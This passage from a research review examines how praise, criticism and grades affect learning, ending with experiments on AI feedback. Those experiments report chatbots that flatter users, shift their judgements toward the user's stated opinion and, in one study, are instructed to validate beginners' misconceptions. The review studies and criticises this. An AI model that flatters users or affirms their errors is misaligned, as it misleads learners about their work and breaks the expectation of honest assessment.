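They then sorted the feedback by how much information it contained:

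| Type of feedback | Number of effects | Average d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement or punishment | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Corrective | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| High-information | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 |

Reinforcement and punishment are pleasant or unpleasant consequences that contain very little information about the task. Wisniewski and colleagues use "corrective feedback" to mean feedback that tells students whether they were right and usually gives the correct answer. High-information feedback does this too, and also helps students monitor their own learning, for example by noticing where their attention slipped. When discussing their results, the researchers describe it more loosely as feedback that helps students understand what mistakes they made, why they made them and how to avoid them. The corrective reply to the uniforms paragraph would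 come close to that description, since it explains why "proves" is too strong and how the student could check the claim.

An effect of 0.99 means that the average student with high-information feedback did better than about 84% of the comparison group. That effect is probably too large to take at face value. It comes from only 42 effects, and the researchers categorised studies from their abstracts. Only about a third of all the effects fell into any of the three categories. Studies with rich feedback may also have provided more teaching in general. The order of the three types is more believable than the size of the gaps between them, because it fits the earlier finding that feedback worked better when it included the correct solution.

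The 0.24 for reinforcement or punishment combines rewards with punishments, and the rewards can be music or prizes as well as kind words, so it isn't an estimate of the effect of praise. It does suggest that making people feel good or bad about a result, without telling them much about it, achieves relatively little. The results for motivation support this. Feedback had an average effect of 0.33 on outcomes such as interest and persistence, but 21% of those effects were negative, and 86% of the feedback that produced the negative effects consisted of uninformative rewards or punishments.

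### Why the estimate fell from 0.79

In 2007 Hattie and Timperley gave the average effect of feedback as 0.79, about twice the average of all the influences on achievement that Hattie had studied. Teachers and consultants have repeated the number ever since, but a later estimate is much lower, at 0.48.

The earlier figure was an average of the results of whole meta-analyses, each counted equally however many studies it included. A meta-analysis with 54 effects and an average of 1.13 therefore had as much influence as Kluger and DeNisi's, with 470 effects and an average of 0.38. A study that appeared in several meta-analyses also counted several times. Wisniewski and colleagues instead worked with the individual studies, removed the duplicates and gave more weight to precise results.

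They think the estimate fell mainly because they left out many studies that had missing data or had nothing to do with education or learning, however. The switch to a random-effects model can't be the reason, since it raised the estimate. Their data included many small studies with large effects, and a fixed-effect model would have given only 0.41.

The 0.79 is also hard to reconstruct from the 2007 article. The article lists 13 averages from earlier meta-analyses, ranging from 0.12 to 1.24. Their simple mean is 0.53, and their mean weighted by number of effects is about 0.45. Several of the highest averages come from research on combinations of teaching methods, such as "cues, participation, reinforcement, feedback, and correctives", so they don't measure the effect of feedback alone. Kluger and DeNisi had excluded such studies.

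The lower estimate is therefore the better one, and even 0.48 may be too high. About a quarter of the effects came from studies that compared the same students before and after feedback, with no control group. Students usually improve with practice anyway, and these studies had an average d of 0.63. Studies with a control group averaged 0.42, almost the same as Kluger and DeNisi's 0.41. The before-and-after studies may also help explain why only 17% of the effects were negative here, half the proportion in the earlier meta-analysis.

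### Mixed tasks, old studies and missing failures

A common objection to meta-analyses is that they average things that don't belong together, and the objection is a strong one here. Wisniewski and colleagues' examples range from feedback on a handstand to feedback on a foreign language, and from kindergarten children to university professors. Their I², the percentage of the variation between studies that is due to real differences and not chance, was 83%. Sorting the studies by type of feedback left most of this variation unexplained, with an I² of 81% for corrective feedback alone.

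The effects vary so much that the average of 0.48 is a poor prediction for any particular classroom. Wisniewski and colleagues also warn against putting too much weight on the average.

The studies are also old. Half of the effects came from work published in 1985 or earlier, and only 15% came from the fifteen years before the analysis. Many of Kluger and DeNisi's studies took place outside classrooms, often with short tasks unlike schoolwork. An undergraduate pressing buttons in a laboratory for an hour has little reason to care about a stranger's praise, but a student may remember a teacher's comment for years.

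The published average also tends to be too high because researchers and journals are less likely to publish disappointing results. Wisniewski and colleagues found signs of this. The average d was 0.49 in journal articles and 0.36 in dissertations, which universities usually make available whatever the outcome. The journal results also had the lopsided pattern that appears when small studies with weak or negative effects are missing, but the dissertation results did not.

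The two big meta-analyses also support each other less than they seem to, because Wisniewski and colleagues included part of Kluger and DeNisi's data. Both mostly compare feedback with no feedback. To decide whether a tutor should praise less, a developer needs a comparison of two groups that get the same corrections, with only one also getting praise, and neither meta-analysis isolates that comparison.

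More recent theory focuses more on the student. Daumiller and Meyer (2026), in *Advancing feedback research in educational psychology*, propose a model in which students must notice a comment, read it, understand it and accept it before they decide whether to act on it. Feedback can fail at any of these steps. For example, a student who is anxious about mathematics may stop paying attention to corrections, and another may understand a correction but reject it because it came from an AI. The model also includes the task, the student's relationship with whoever gives the feedback, and the surrounding culture, such as whether a class treats mistakes as shameful.

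This helps explain how the same comment could help one student and harm another, and it gives researchers a list of things to measure. But the model includes so many influences that almost any result would fit it. Feedback intervention theory is cruder, but it makes a testable prediction: feedback that draws attention to the self should do worse, whether it is kind or cruel.

### Meta-analyses of AI feedback

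None of those studies tested a large language model. Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?*, combined 41 studies, with 4,813 students in total, to compare AI feedback with feedback from teachers or other students. The average effect on performance was 0.25 in favour of AI, measured with Hedges' g, which is d corrected for small samples. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 0.60, so the difference was not statistically significant. A separate analysis of studies on language and writing gave a similar result.

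Kaliisa and colleagues conclude that AI feedback is potentially as effective as human feedback. Their result doesn't establish that the two are equally effective, because the interval runs from AI feedback being slightly worse to its being much better. The language and writing studies had an I² of 95%, which means their results were even less consistent than those of the older feedback studies.

The comparison also combines different kinds of feedback on both sides. Human feedback includes comments from trained teachers and from classmates, who may be no better at writing than the student. Kaliisa and colleagues count grammar checkers such as Grammarly as artificial intelligence, along with ChatGPT. A grammar checker that underlines a misspelt word has little opportunity to flatter, so its effect is not evidence of how a chatbot that calls the essay compelling would affect the student.

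Drawing on feedback intervention theory, Kaliisa and colleagues suggest that AI might keep students' attention on the task by avoiding emotionally charged responses. That may be true of a grammar checker. But in one of the studies they review, Guo and Wang found that ChatGPT gave more praise and more instructions than teachers did, while teachers more often gave information and asked questions. An average over all AI systems can't show whether the ones that praise more produce less learning.

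On average, students viewed AI feedback slightly less favourably than human feedback (g = −0.20), the opposite direction from the performance result. But the interval, from −0.67 to 0.27, was too wide to show a real difference.

Earlier meta-analyses of automated writing feedback found larger effects. Kaliisa and colleagues cite one by Fleckenstein and colleagues, with an average effect of 0.55 across 20 studies, and one by Zhai and Ma, with an average of 0.86 across 26 studies. Those researchers mainly asked whether automated feedback improves writing, which is an easier test to pass than outperforming human feedback. The larger effects therefore don't mean that older software was better than current AI.

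The measured effect of feedback also depends on when students are tested. In a 1995 meta-analysis of feedback in computer-based teaching, which Kaliisa and colleagues also describe, Azevedo and Bernard found an average effect of 0.80 on immediate tests and 0.35 on later ones. The delayed figure comes from only nine studies, which were not simply the same studies with a second test, so forgetting may not explain the whole difference. Still, the benefit of a tutor's feedback could shrink by more than half between the lesson and the exam.

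## Experiments on praise and on criticism from people

Lipnevich and Smith (2008), in *Response to Assessment Feedback*, isolated the effect of adding praise to the same corrections, which the meta-analyses could not do. Their experiment included 464 introductory psychology students at two American universities. They also varied whether students saw a grade and whether students believed the comments came from their instructor or from a computer. Of the experiments that predate chatbots, this one is probably the closest to a student showing a draft to a chatbot.

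### The same comments with and without praise

As part of the course, each student wrote an essay of about 500 words, using theories of motivation to explain why they kept doing something they didn't enjoy. A week later they returned to the computer lab, saw their feedback and revised the essay. First drafts averaged 74 out of 100. E-rater, an automated scoring program from the testing company ETS, scored the writing for 30% of the mark, and two people scored the content for the other 70%.

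The students were divided into twelve groups. A third of the students got detailed comments that seemed to come from the instructor, a third got equivalent comments that seemed to come from a computer, and a third got no comments. Each third was divided further by whether students saw their grade and whether they got praise. Both sets of comments combined e-rater's remarks on grammar and style with standard remarks on content that the researchers had written. The "instructor" addressed students by their first names and appeared on the screen as a drawing of a professor.

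The praise was a short opening message. It called an essay with 80 or more marks "an excellent start", one in the seventies "a very good start" and anything lower "a good start", then said there was room for improvement. This is mild outcome praise, and it was stronger for better essays. It was arguably too kind only to the students with the lowest marks, some of them in the fifties.

The table shows the average mark for the revised essay, adjusted for the mark on the first draft.

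| | Without praise | With praise |
|---|---|---|
| Grade hidden | 79.8 | 79.1 |
| Grade shown | 77.7 | 79.3 |

Overall, praise made a difference of 0.4 marks, which was not significant. Detailed comments raised the average by between 4 and 8 marks, depending on their apparent source and whether students saw a grade.

Lipnevich and Smith conclude that praise reduces the harm a grade does, and that comments work best with neither a grade nor praise. The first conclusion has better support. With about 115 students in each cell of the table and an adjusted standard deviation of 5.1, the standard error of a difference between two cells is roughly 0.67 marks. Among students who saw a grade, praise raised marks by 1.6, or 2.3 standard errors. Among the others, it lowered marks by 0.8, or 1.1 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. Both comparisons include students who got no comments.

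The experiment gives little reason to think that a sentence of praise makes good comments less effective, as Hattie and Timperley feared. It also gives little reason to think that praise improves a revision, unless the student sees a grade too.

The effect of the grade depended on who seemed to have given it:

| | No comments | Comments from the "computer" | Comments from the "instructor" |
|---|---|---|---|
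| Grade hidden | 74.7 | 80.9 | 82.7 |
| Grade shown | 75.4 | 80.4 | 79.6 |

Seeing a grade from the instructor lowered students' scores by about three marks, while seeing one from the computer barely lowered them. Students who saw a grade also reported more negative emotions and less confidence in their ability to do well.

The harm from grades may be temporary. NCME's *Should You Show the Grade* (2026), a note from an American association of testing researchers, describes students who moved between seeing grades and not seeing them. Their performance and emotions shifted when they switched, but both had returned to normal by the second round, whether or not the students saw grades. The researchers think the change itself disrupted the students.

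### What praise did to mood, motivation and ratings

After revising, Lipnevich and Smith's students answered eight questions about how much they had wanted to do well and how hard they had tried. On a scale from 8 to 56, students who had received praise averaged 47.3 and those who had not averaged 49.1. The difference is small (d of about 0.27), but it runs against the usual belief that praise motivates.

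Praise had no significant effect on students' positive or negative emotions, or on how helpful or accurate they found the feedback. This was a weak test, because the praise was only one mild, standard sentence. The researchers suspect that more detailed and personal praise would have produced stronger reactions.

The apparent source did affect the ratings. Students rated the instructor's comments 6.1 for helpfulness on average and the computer's 5.4, but the two groups' revisions did not differ significantly overall. The comments were nearly the same, though the instructor's were more definite. Where the instructor told a student "You are missing two of the components", the computer said that the student might need to discuss all of them. This difference may partly explain why students preferred the instructor's comments.

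The experiment ended with the revision and didn't test whether the students wrote a better essay the next time, so it can't show whether any kind of feedback led to learning.

### How students took the praise

Two weeks later, 49 of the students discussed their feedback in six small groups (Lipnevich and Smith, 2009, *I really need feedback to learn*). All the groups considered detailed comments the most useful part, and one student said that "praise without comments is not worth much."

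Students who thought the praise came from their instructor mostly enjoyed it. One said that hearing her first name made her feel the instructor really knew her, and that she wanted to do even better. Another had been angry about a mark of 68 but "wasn't too devastated because he said I could do it". A third took the praise as a sign that the essay might already be good enough, which would be a reason to revise less.

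Praise that contradicted the grade was less welcome. A student with a grade of 77 called it "sugar coating", and one with 73 didn't think the professor was serious. Students who thought the praise came from a computer found it "too generic" or "meaningless", and assumed everyone had received the same sentence. Everyone had, including the students who were touched by their instructor's praise.

The computer had some advantages. One student with a low mark was relieved that the professor hadn't read such a bad essay, and some expected a machine to be less biased. But students found the computer's criticism easier to reject. In one group of eight, seven felt some of its suggestions didn't apply to their essays, and several students said they ignored the ones they doubted.

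The students' comments about high marks may matter most for over-positive feedback. One student who got an 85 was satisfied with it and "just did some spelling corrections", and others had done much the same. These marks were as fair as the researchers could make them. If a fair 85 can end a student's interest in revising, an undeserved 9 out of 10 for the uniforms paragraph could do so before the student has fixed its main fault. This evidence is only suggestive, because the experimenter led the discussions and the students were recalling their reactions from two weeks before.

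*Task-Involving and Ego-Involving Properties of Evaluation* (Butler, 1987) tested praise as a replacement for comments. In three sessions, 200 fifth- and sixth-graders worked on tasks with many possible answers. After each of the first two sessions, one group got individual comments, another got numerical grades, a third got a standard sentence of praise, and a fourth got nothing. In the third session, the comments group did best. Both the stronger and the weaker pupils in that group improved on their first session, while the other groups did about the same as before or worse.

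Yet the children who got praise felt the most successful. They were more interested in the tasks than those who got grades, so the praise had some benefit. But it gave them a wrong idea of how well they were doing, and they got no comments that could have corrected it.

### Praise for intelligence and praise for effort

A student told "You are clearly a gifted writer" may react differently to the next low mark than one told "You worked hard on this". Mueller and Dweck (1998) tested this idea in six studies with fifth-graders, reported in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*.

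In the first experiment, 128 children had four minutes to work on ten puzzles that involved finding the missing piece of a pattern. An experimenter then told every child that they had done very well and had solved at least 80% of the puzzles they answered, whatever their real score. One group also heard "You must be smart at these problems," and another heard "You must have worked hard at these problems." A third group got no explanation for their success.

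On average, the children had actually solved 5.2 of the 7.9 puzzles they attempted, or about two-thirds. Many children in all three groups therefore got an inflated mark, and the groups differed only in the reason they heard for it.

Next, the children chose what kind of problems they would like to do. They then worked on a much harder set, heard that they had done "a lot worse", and answered questions about the experience. Finally, they tried a third set, as easy as the first.

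| | Praise for intelligence | Praise, no explanation | Praise for effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred problems that would make them look good over ones they would learn from | 67% | about 50% | 8% |
| Wanted to take the problems home (1 to 6) | 3.3 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Enjoyed the problems (1 to 6) | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| Change in puzzles solved, first set to third | −0.9 | +0.1 | +1.2 |

The gap in the last row between children praised for intelligence and those praised for effort is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large for one sentence of praise. The results fit Corpus and Good's reasoning that children who link success with being smart will link failure with being dumb. The children praised for intelligence blamed their failure more on low ability, while those praised for effort blamed it more on not working hard enough.

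In their second study, Mueller and Dweck asked 51 children about enjoyment and persistence before any of them had failed, and the groups did not differ significantly. If praise for intelligence does harm, then, the harm does not show until a child fails, so a star rating that a student gives right after the compliment could not reveal it.

In *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things* (2019), Li and Bates repeated the experiment in three studies with 624 Chinese children aged 9 to 13. The first study followed the original closely. Children praised for effort did better after failing, but the result was only just significant (p = 0.049, against the usual threshold of 0.05), and none of the eight measures of motivation and blame showed an effect. In the other two studies, the type of praise had no significant effect on performance after failure, whether the puzzles were moderate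 or harder.

The one positive result, from the first study, was also small. Li and Bates's earlier manuscript, *Does mindset affect children's ability, school achievement, or response to challenge?*, puts the gap at 0.24 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the original 1.3, and in that version's analysis it was not significant. Each study had roughly 200 children and an 85% chance of detecting a gap of 0.3, so the researchers were very unlikely to miss a gap of 1.3.

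The two experiments differed in how accurate the children's feedback was. At least half the children in the first Chinese study solved all ten opening puzzles, so the good news they heard was true, while many of the American children heard good news they had not earned. Praise for intelligence might do more harm when it is also false. But the researchers made the opening puzzles harder in their second study and still found no effect. Culture might also explain the different results, though that explanation is easy to offer for any failed replication.

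The distinction between the two kinds of praise has some other support. Haimovitz and Corpus (2011), in *Effects of person versus process praise on student motivation*, gave 111 college students person praise, process praise or no praise for their work on puzzles, and then had them fail. Students given process praise enjoyed the work more and felt more competent than those given person praise. Calling a student clever may still do a little harm, but the better reason to prefer "You found a real case" to "You are clearly a gifted writer" is that the first comment identifies something the student can do again.

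### When praise helps

There is still a good case for praise. In *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation*, Henderlong and Lepper (2002) reviewed about thirty years of research on whether praise makes people more likely to do something for its own sake. In some experiments, it clearly did. Undergraduates who were praised while solving puzzles spent longer on them and found them more interesting than those given neutral feedback. In another experiment, adults who had been praised chose to do more puzzles in their free time.

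A meta-analysis found that praise increased the interest that both children and college students reported in an activity. Only the college students went on to spend more of their free time on it.

Henderlong and Lepper conclude that praise can raise motivation, lower it or leave it unchanged. For it to help, the child first has to believe that it is sincere. It then works best when it meets four further conditions:

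- It leads children to credit their success to something they control, such as effort or method.
- It supports their sense of acting by choice, without pressure to please an adult.
- It shows them that they are competent, without relying on comparisons with other children.
- It sets standards that they can reach.

"You found a real case instead of just giving your opinion" meets these conditions fairly well. "You are one of the finest young writers I have ever read" ranks the student against others, sets a standard nobody could keep meeting, and is hard to believe.

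Sincerity comes first because a child who dismisses a compliment won't be influenced by its other qualities. Henderlong and Lepper suspect that children most easily dismiss very general or gushing praise. For example, a child who hears "You're such an angel!" may remember stealing cookies that morning. But they admit that hardly anyone had tested this, partly because true and false praise are difficult to compare in a controlled experiment. They also cite research in which the least effective human tutors gave the most effusive praise. Tutors may also praise more when a lesson is going badly, so this doesn't show that the praise made them ineffective.

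Even sincere praise can lead students to doubt their ability. In an experiment by Meyer and colleagues that Henderlong and Lepper describe, pairs of adults took a test of ability and then solved a related task in front of two supposed teachers, who knew their test results. The teachers told both adults that their answers were correct, but praised only one of them. Those praised typically concluded that they had done badly on the test, and felt worse. They seem to have reasoned that teachers praise an ordinary success only if they expected a failure.

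This complicates the idea of warranted praise. Under the formula that Vennemeyer and colleagues use, people with lower expected ability warrant more praise for the same answer, but a student who notices the extra praise may also notice the low expectation. The experiment was quite artificial, as Henderlong and Lepper point out, because two students seldom do equally well and hear each other's feedback. A student alone with a chatbot has nobody to compare with. (Vennemeyer and colleagues based their method on the same review, but left out the condition about acting by choice, because people don't generally think an AI praises them for strategic reasons.)

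The effect of praise also depends on the type of task. In experiments by Baumeister and colleagues, which Lipnevich and Smith review, praise improved performance on a task that needed only effort but worsened it on tasks that needed skill. The researchers favor the explanation that praise makes people self-conscious. Finding the hole in an argument takes skill, so praise just before a revision could make students worse at it.

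### Inflated praise and self-esteem

Brummelman and colleagues tested exaggerated praise in experiments published in 2014. Children aged 8 to 12 copied a painting by Van Gogh and then received a note that they believed was from a professional painter. Some children received praise for making a beautiful drawing, others for making an "incredibly beautiful" one, and a third group received a note without praise. The children then chose which pictures to copy next, knowing that they would make more mistakes on the difficult ones but might learn more.

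Inflated praise made children with low self-esteem less willing to choose difficult pictures, and children with high self-esteem more willing. One explanation is that the word "incredibly" sets a standard, and children who doubt themselves avoid anything that might show they can't meet it. The result concerns a single choice made right after the praise, so it doesn't show that the children learned less about drawing.

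The same researchers found that adults were especially likely to give inflated praise to children with low self-esteem. If both findings hold, adults give inflated praise most often to the children it is most likely to discourage.

### Criticism with high standards and an assurance

Criticism can also discourage people. Researchers who combined 78 studies of negative feedback found that people who received it were less interested in the task than people who received positive feedback, but not reliably less interested than people who received neutral feedback or none. The loss of interest was smaller when the criticism explained how to improve, compared the work with a fixed standard rather than with other people's work, or was given in person.

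A critic can also explain why they are giving criticism. In the 1999 experiments by Cohen, Steele and Ross, Black and white undergraduates wrote a letter in praise of a favourite teacher, which they thought might be published. The researchers attached each student's photograph to their letter, so the students knew the reviewer could see their race. All the students then received detailed criticism.

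When students received only the criticism, Black students were more likely than white students to see the reviewer as biased, and they were less motivated to revise. Adding a statement about the reviewer's high standards and an assurance that the student could meet them worked better than adding general praise. Black students who received both responded as well as white students did. The statement about high standards was less effective without the assurance.

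It makes sense that both parts are needed. A student who gets a page of criticism may wonder whether the reviewer is prejudiced or thinks the student is hopeless. High standards explain the amount of criticism but not the reviewer's opinion of the student. The student learns that opinion from the assurance, which would sound hollow if the standards were low.

In Yeager and colleagues' 2014 experiments, seventh-graders wrote essays about a personal hero. After teachers criticized the essays, the researchers attached a handwritten note to each one, without the teachers knowing which student got which version. One version told the student, "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them." The other said only that the comments were there to provide feedback. In the first experiment, students could choose whether to revise. About 17% of Black students who got the feedback-only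 note revised their essays, compared with about 70% of those who got the high-expectations note. The increase among white students was smaller.

An increase that large should be treated with caution because the first experiment had only 44 students. Those students also knew the teacher whose expectations the note described. Students in Lipnevich and Smith's discussions dismissed a computer's praise as something everyone got, and they might dismiss a computer's assurances for the same reason.

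The assurance differs from praise because it concerns what the student can do next and doesn't evaluate the draft. A teacher can add it to a low mark without inflating the assessment. For the uniforms paragraph, it might read: "I'm being strict about 'proves' because I expect arguments that hold up. You went and found a real case, so I know you can test one." An assurance can still be false if the teacher has no reason to think the student can do what it says.

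This may also help explain the essay experiment at the start of this section. The "praise" there was partly encouragement, since it included an instruction to take some time and make the essay better. The student with 68 marks remembered it as the professor saying "I could do it". So some of the benefit to students who saw a grade may have come from the encouragement rather than the compliment.

### Results by outcome and by learner

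The experiments give different answers depending on what the researchers measured:

| Outcome | Praise | Criticism and correction |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Raised interest in several experiments, but slightly lowered reported motivation in the essay experiment | Less interest than after positive feedback, but about as much as after none |
| Persistence | After failure, lower with praise for intelligence than for effort in the American studies, but not in the Chinese ones | More students revised when they also got high standards and an assurance |
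| Revision | No overall gain, but some benefit to students who saw a grade | Detailed comments added 4 to 8 marks |
| Performance on later tasks | No improvement when praise replaced comments in Butler's experiment | Comments improved performance in the same experiment |

The evidence on learning is the most limited. Butler's third session comes closest to measuring learning, because the children worked after the feedback had ended, but it did not test praise and comments together.

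The weakest writers in Lipnevich and Smith's experiment, who had 69 marks or fewer for their first draft, benefited from detailed comments as the others did. Praise made no significant difference to them. Among those who got the instructor's comments, students who saw their grade ended up five marks lower than those who didn't (72.1 against 77.2). Among those who got the computer's comments, students who saw their grade ended up about three marks higher (75.5 against 72.1). Each of these groups had only about 20 students, so the exact figures are uncertain, but they suggest that a weak student may find an honest low mark easier to accept from a machine than from a teacher.

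Children interpret praise differently as they get older, according to the research that Henderlong and Lepper review. Up to about third grade, they tend to take praise literally. If they see two pupils do equally well and only one is praised, they think that pupil is more able. Older children think the praised pupil is less able, because they have realised that people who need more effort for the same result may have less ability.

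Daumiller and Meyer cite research in which students who wanted to improve and believed they could reacted more positively to feedback, found it more useful and engaged with it more deeply. Such students may need little praise to keep reading a list of faults in their work.

Experience seems to shift people's preferences in the same direction. In studies Finkelstein and Fishbach published in 2012, students in advanced French classes were more interested than beginners in having an instructor who pointed out their mistakes. In the same research, experienced environmentalists gave more money to the cause after hearing what they were doing wrong, while novices gave more after hearing what they were doing right.

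Finkelstein and Fishbach argue that beginners are still deciding whether to commit themselves, and praise suggests that the activity is worth continuing. Experts have already committed and want to know how far they still have to go. The studies measured what feedback people wanted and what they did next, not how much French they learned. The results support giving a beginner some encouragement, but a beginner who writes "proves" still needs to hear what is wrong with it.

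## Experiments that vary how flattering the AI feedback is

The results of experiments on human praise and criticism may not apply to a chatbot that praises nearly everyone. A direct test has to change how flattering an AI is while keeping the rest of its feedback the same. Few researchers have tried this, and keeping the rest the same is hard.

### One model with four personas

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different standing instructions to create four personas:

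- The objective persona had to put accuracy above agreement, point out flaws without being asked, and skip unnecessary praise.
- The mildly flattering persona had to open with agreement and raise any concerns gently.
- The strongly flattering persona had to agree even if it had doubts, and never say that the user was wrong.
- The default persona had no extra instructions, so it behaved much as the model normally does.

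The instructions changed the model's behaviour but hardly affected its knowledge. On a broad test of academic questions, all four personas got 53% or 54% right. When a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, the objective persona ended with the right one 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default persona, 45% for the mildly flattering one and 9% for the strongly flattering one.

Another test is closer to what students do. Each persona commented on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user such as "I wrote" or "I really like". GPT-4o then judged which of the two comments was more positive. The table shows, excluding ties, how often it chose the comment that followed the remark. 50% would mean the remark made no difference.

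| Persona | "I really like" | "I wrote" | "I did not write" | "I really dislike" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 65.2% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 7.1% |
| Default | 94.7% | 79.5% | 45.6% | 2.2% |
| Mildly flattering | 91.6% | 81.1% | 39.1% | 0.8% |
| Strongly flattering | 90.4% | 80.8% | 37.6% | 1.1% |

By default, when the model's feedback changed, it nearly always moved toward the user's opinion. Instructions to be objective greatly reduced the effect of users saying they liked the work, but not the effect of saying they disliked it. Even with those instructions, stated dislike made the feedback more negative in about 93% of comparisons that weren't ties. A student who wants an independent opinion should probably ask for it without giving their own.

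The percentages leave out ties, so they can overstate how often the remark changed the feedback. If feedback became more positive in 38 of 100 comparisons, became less positive in 2 and tied in 60, the figure would be 95%, although the remark had an effect in only 40 cases. The test also compares each persona with itself, so a model that called every poem a masterpiece would show no effect because its feedback could not become more positive. This may be why the strongly flattering persona's feedback shifted no more than the default one's.

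### Feedback on two emails

Naveed and Fain then tested how the personas affected people's writing. They recruited 198 adults in the United States, most of whom were not students, and randomly assigned each to one persona. Everyone wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They wrote each first draft alone, got at least two rounds of feedback, and revised the email themselves. The model had instructions not to rewrite it.

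Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored each draft from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, using the rubric for an email task in TOEFL, a test of English. It had no information about which persona gave the feedback or whether the draft was a first or final one. The last column of the table gives figures adjusted for the task and the first draft's score.

| Persona | Words added | Gain in score | Final score compared with default (95% confidence interval) |
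|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 14.7 | 0.34 | +0.03 (−0.13 to 0.18) |
| Default | 8.9 | 0.29 | – |
| Mildly flattering | 6.7 | 0.32 | +0.04 (−0.12 to 0.20) |
| Strongly flattering | 8.8 | 0.24 | +0.04 (−0.11 to 0.19) |

People who had the objective persona added significantly more words, about eight, than those who had the mildly flattering one. Neither a broader measure of how much of the text they changed nor the quality of the final emails differed significantly between personas.

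This is weak evidence that flattery is harmless. The confidence interval runs from a 0.13-point advantage for the default persona to a 0.18-point advantage for the objective one. An advantage of 0.18 points is small on a five-point scale, but it is more than half the average gain from revising, which was only 0.30 points. Because everybody got feedback, the study also can't show how much of that gain came from the feedback and how much from rereading the email.

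Flattery was also unlikely to do harm in this task. The instructions listed what each email had to include, such as the date the package arrived, and 64% of the participants rated their own English as advanced. A missing date is much easier to find than the gap in the uniforms paragraph. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that the emails may have been too easy to reveal large differences.

All four personas also had instructions to help the participant improve the email and explicit permission to point out problems. The strongly flattering persona may therefore have criticized the emails more than its other instructions suggest. Naveed and Fain measured its flattery on other material, not in its comments on these emails.

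The minimum of two feedback rounds also matters, because flattery could harm a piece of writing by persuading the writer to stop. In Lipnevich and Smith's discussions, a student with a mark of 85 was satisfied and only corrected the spelling. Someone who hears that their email is perfect might ordinarily send it, but people in this study had to ask for feedback again. After that they could stop, and those with flattering personas didn't stop noticeably sooner. People averaged about three exchanges per email whichever persona they had.

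The AI grader could also have hidden a difference. Language models often give essays marks near the middle of the scale, and this one marked in half-point steps, which are coarse for measuring an average gain of 0.30. Its instructions said not to reward length alone, which was sensible because one persona led to longer emails. But no human marked the emails, and a grader from the same company as the tutor may give higher marks for the kinds of changes the tutor suggests.

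### Where the lower ratings come from

In a study separate from the writing task, Naveed and Fain had 200 other people talk with one of the personas about three policies: stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. These participants rated the objective persona lower for respect, satisfaction and trust.

On five-point scales, the objective persona averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly flattering one. It also scored lower than the default persona on satisfaction (3.76 versus 4.41) and trust (3.73 versus 4.26). The default was already quite flattering, and the two more flattering personas did not get significantly higher ratings than it did on any of these measures.

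These findings don't show that students dislike honest comments on their essays. A person discussing plastics, unlike one who submits a draft for feedback, hasn't asked anyone to find faults in their work. The objective persona also differed in tone, because its instructions called for brevity and no filler. Naveed and Fain say they can't separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of how the model expressed it. No persona was designed to combine the warmth of the flattering ones with the frankness of the objective one, as the corrective reply to the uniforms paragraph is meant to do.

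Participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between personas. Their confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the objective persona and 3.6% with the default, although the overall test across the four personas narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.056). PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes other experiments on political conversations, in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. If something similar happens with schoolwork, a flattered student may see no reason to get help, although students, unlike people discussing politics, can compare their opinion of their work with a mark.

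### Harsh criticism with a positive summary

Yang, Uhde and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary*, gave every participant harsh criticism and varied what came with it. They asked 137 people to write a 250-word cover letter for a social media job. A few days later, each person received 150 to 200 words of criticism of their letter and revised it. GPT-4 wrote the criticism, and the researchers had to tell it explicitly to be strict and harsh because models like it tend to be positive.

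About half the participants also got a summary of roughly 50 words in which GPT-4 presented the same criticism positively. One summary called the letter "a promising foundation" and described its faults as chances to improve. Separately, the researchers told each person that their letter had scored either 4 or 2 out of 5 among all candidates, but they assigned these scores at random. Few experiments vary the mark arbitrarily while keeping the comments of the same kind.

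On seven-point scales, the summary made people rate the feedback as fairer (6.2 versus 5.5 without it) and feel more capable while revising (5.0 versus 4.4). It did not make them significantly more likely to say they had used the feedback, and it had no significant effect on how much they changed their letters.

People randomly given the low score revised more than those given the high score. Yang and colleagues compared the words in each person's two drafts with a measure that equals 1 when the wording is essentially the same. It averaged 0.81 for people with the low score and 0.87 for those with the high score. There was no group without a score, so the experiment can't show whether the low score made people work harder or the high score made them relax.

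More revision didn't produce detectably better letters. Two raters who didn't know the study's purpose marked the final versions from 4 to 20. The letters averaged about 13.4 after a low score and 13.0 after a high one. With a standard deviation of about 2.9, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 marks in favour of the high score to 1.4 in favour of the low one. The comparison doesn't adjust for the quality of the first drafts, because the raters marked only the final letters.

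People who got the summary rated their own effort and the quality of their revision higher (5.6 compared with 5.2), but the raters saw no such improvement. A developer who relied on users' own reports would conclude that the summary had improved the writing.

Every participant got the full list of faults, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when praise replaces criticism. The criticism was also harsher than most teachers would write, and some participants resented it. One wrote, "I completely ignored the rudest parts." A positive summary could help more after comments like these than after polite ones. About 29% of participants said they had used generative AI while writing, which may have reduced any difference in quality.

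### Agreeing with beginners' mistakes

The clearest harm appears in an experiment that varied how much a chatbot agreed with students, not how much it praised them. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Jessica Bo and colleagues asked 24 undergraduates, who knew the basics but were not experts, to improve two machine-learning programs with four planted errors each. Students spent 10 to 15 minutes on each program and used a different chatbot for each.

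Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1. Before either replied, another AI model compared the student's question with the solutions and gave the chatbot a list of the student's likely misconceptions. Only one chatbot was instructed to validate the student's beliefs, and the other generally corrected the misconceptions.

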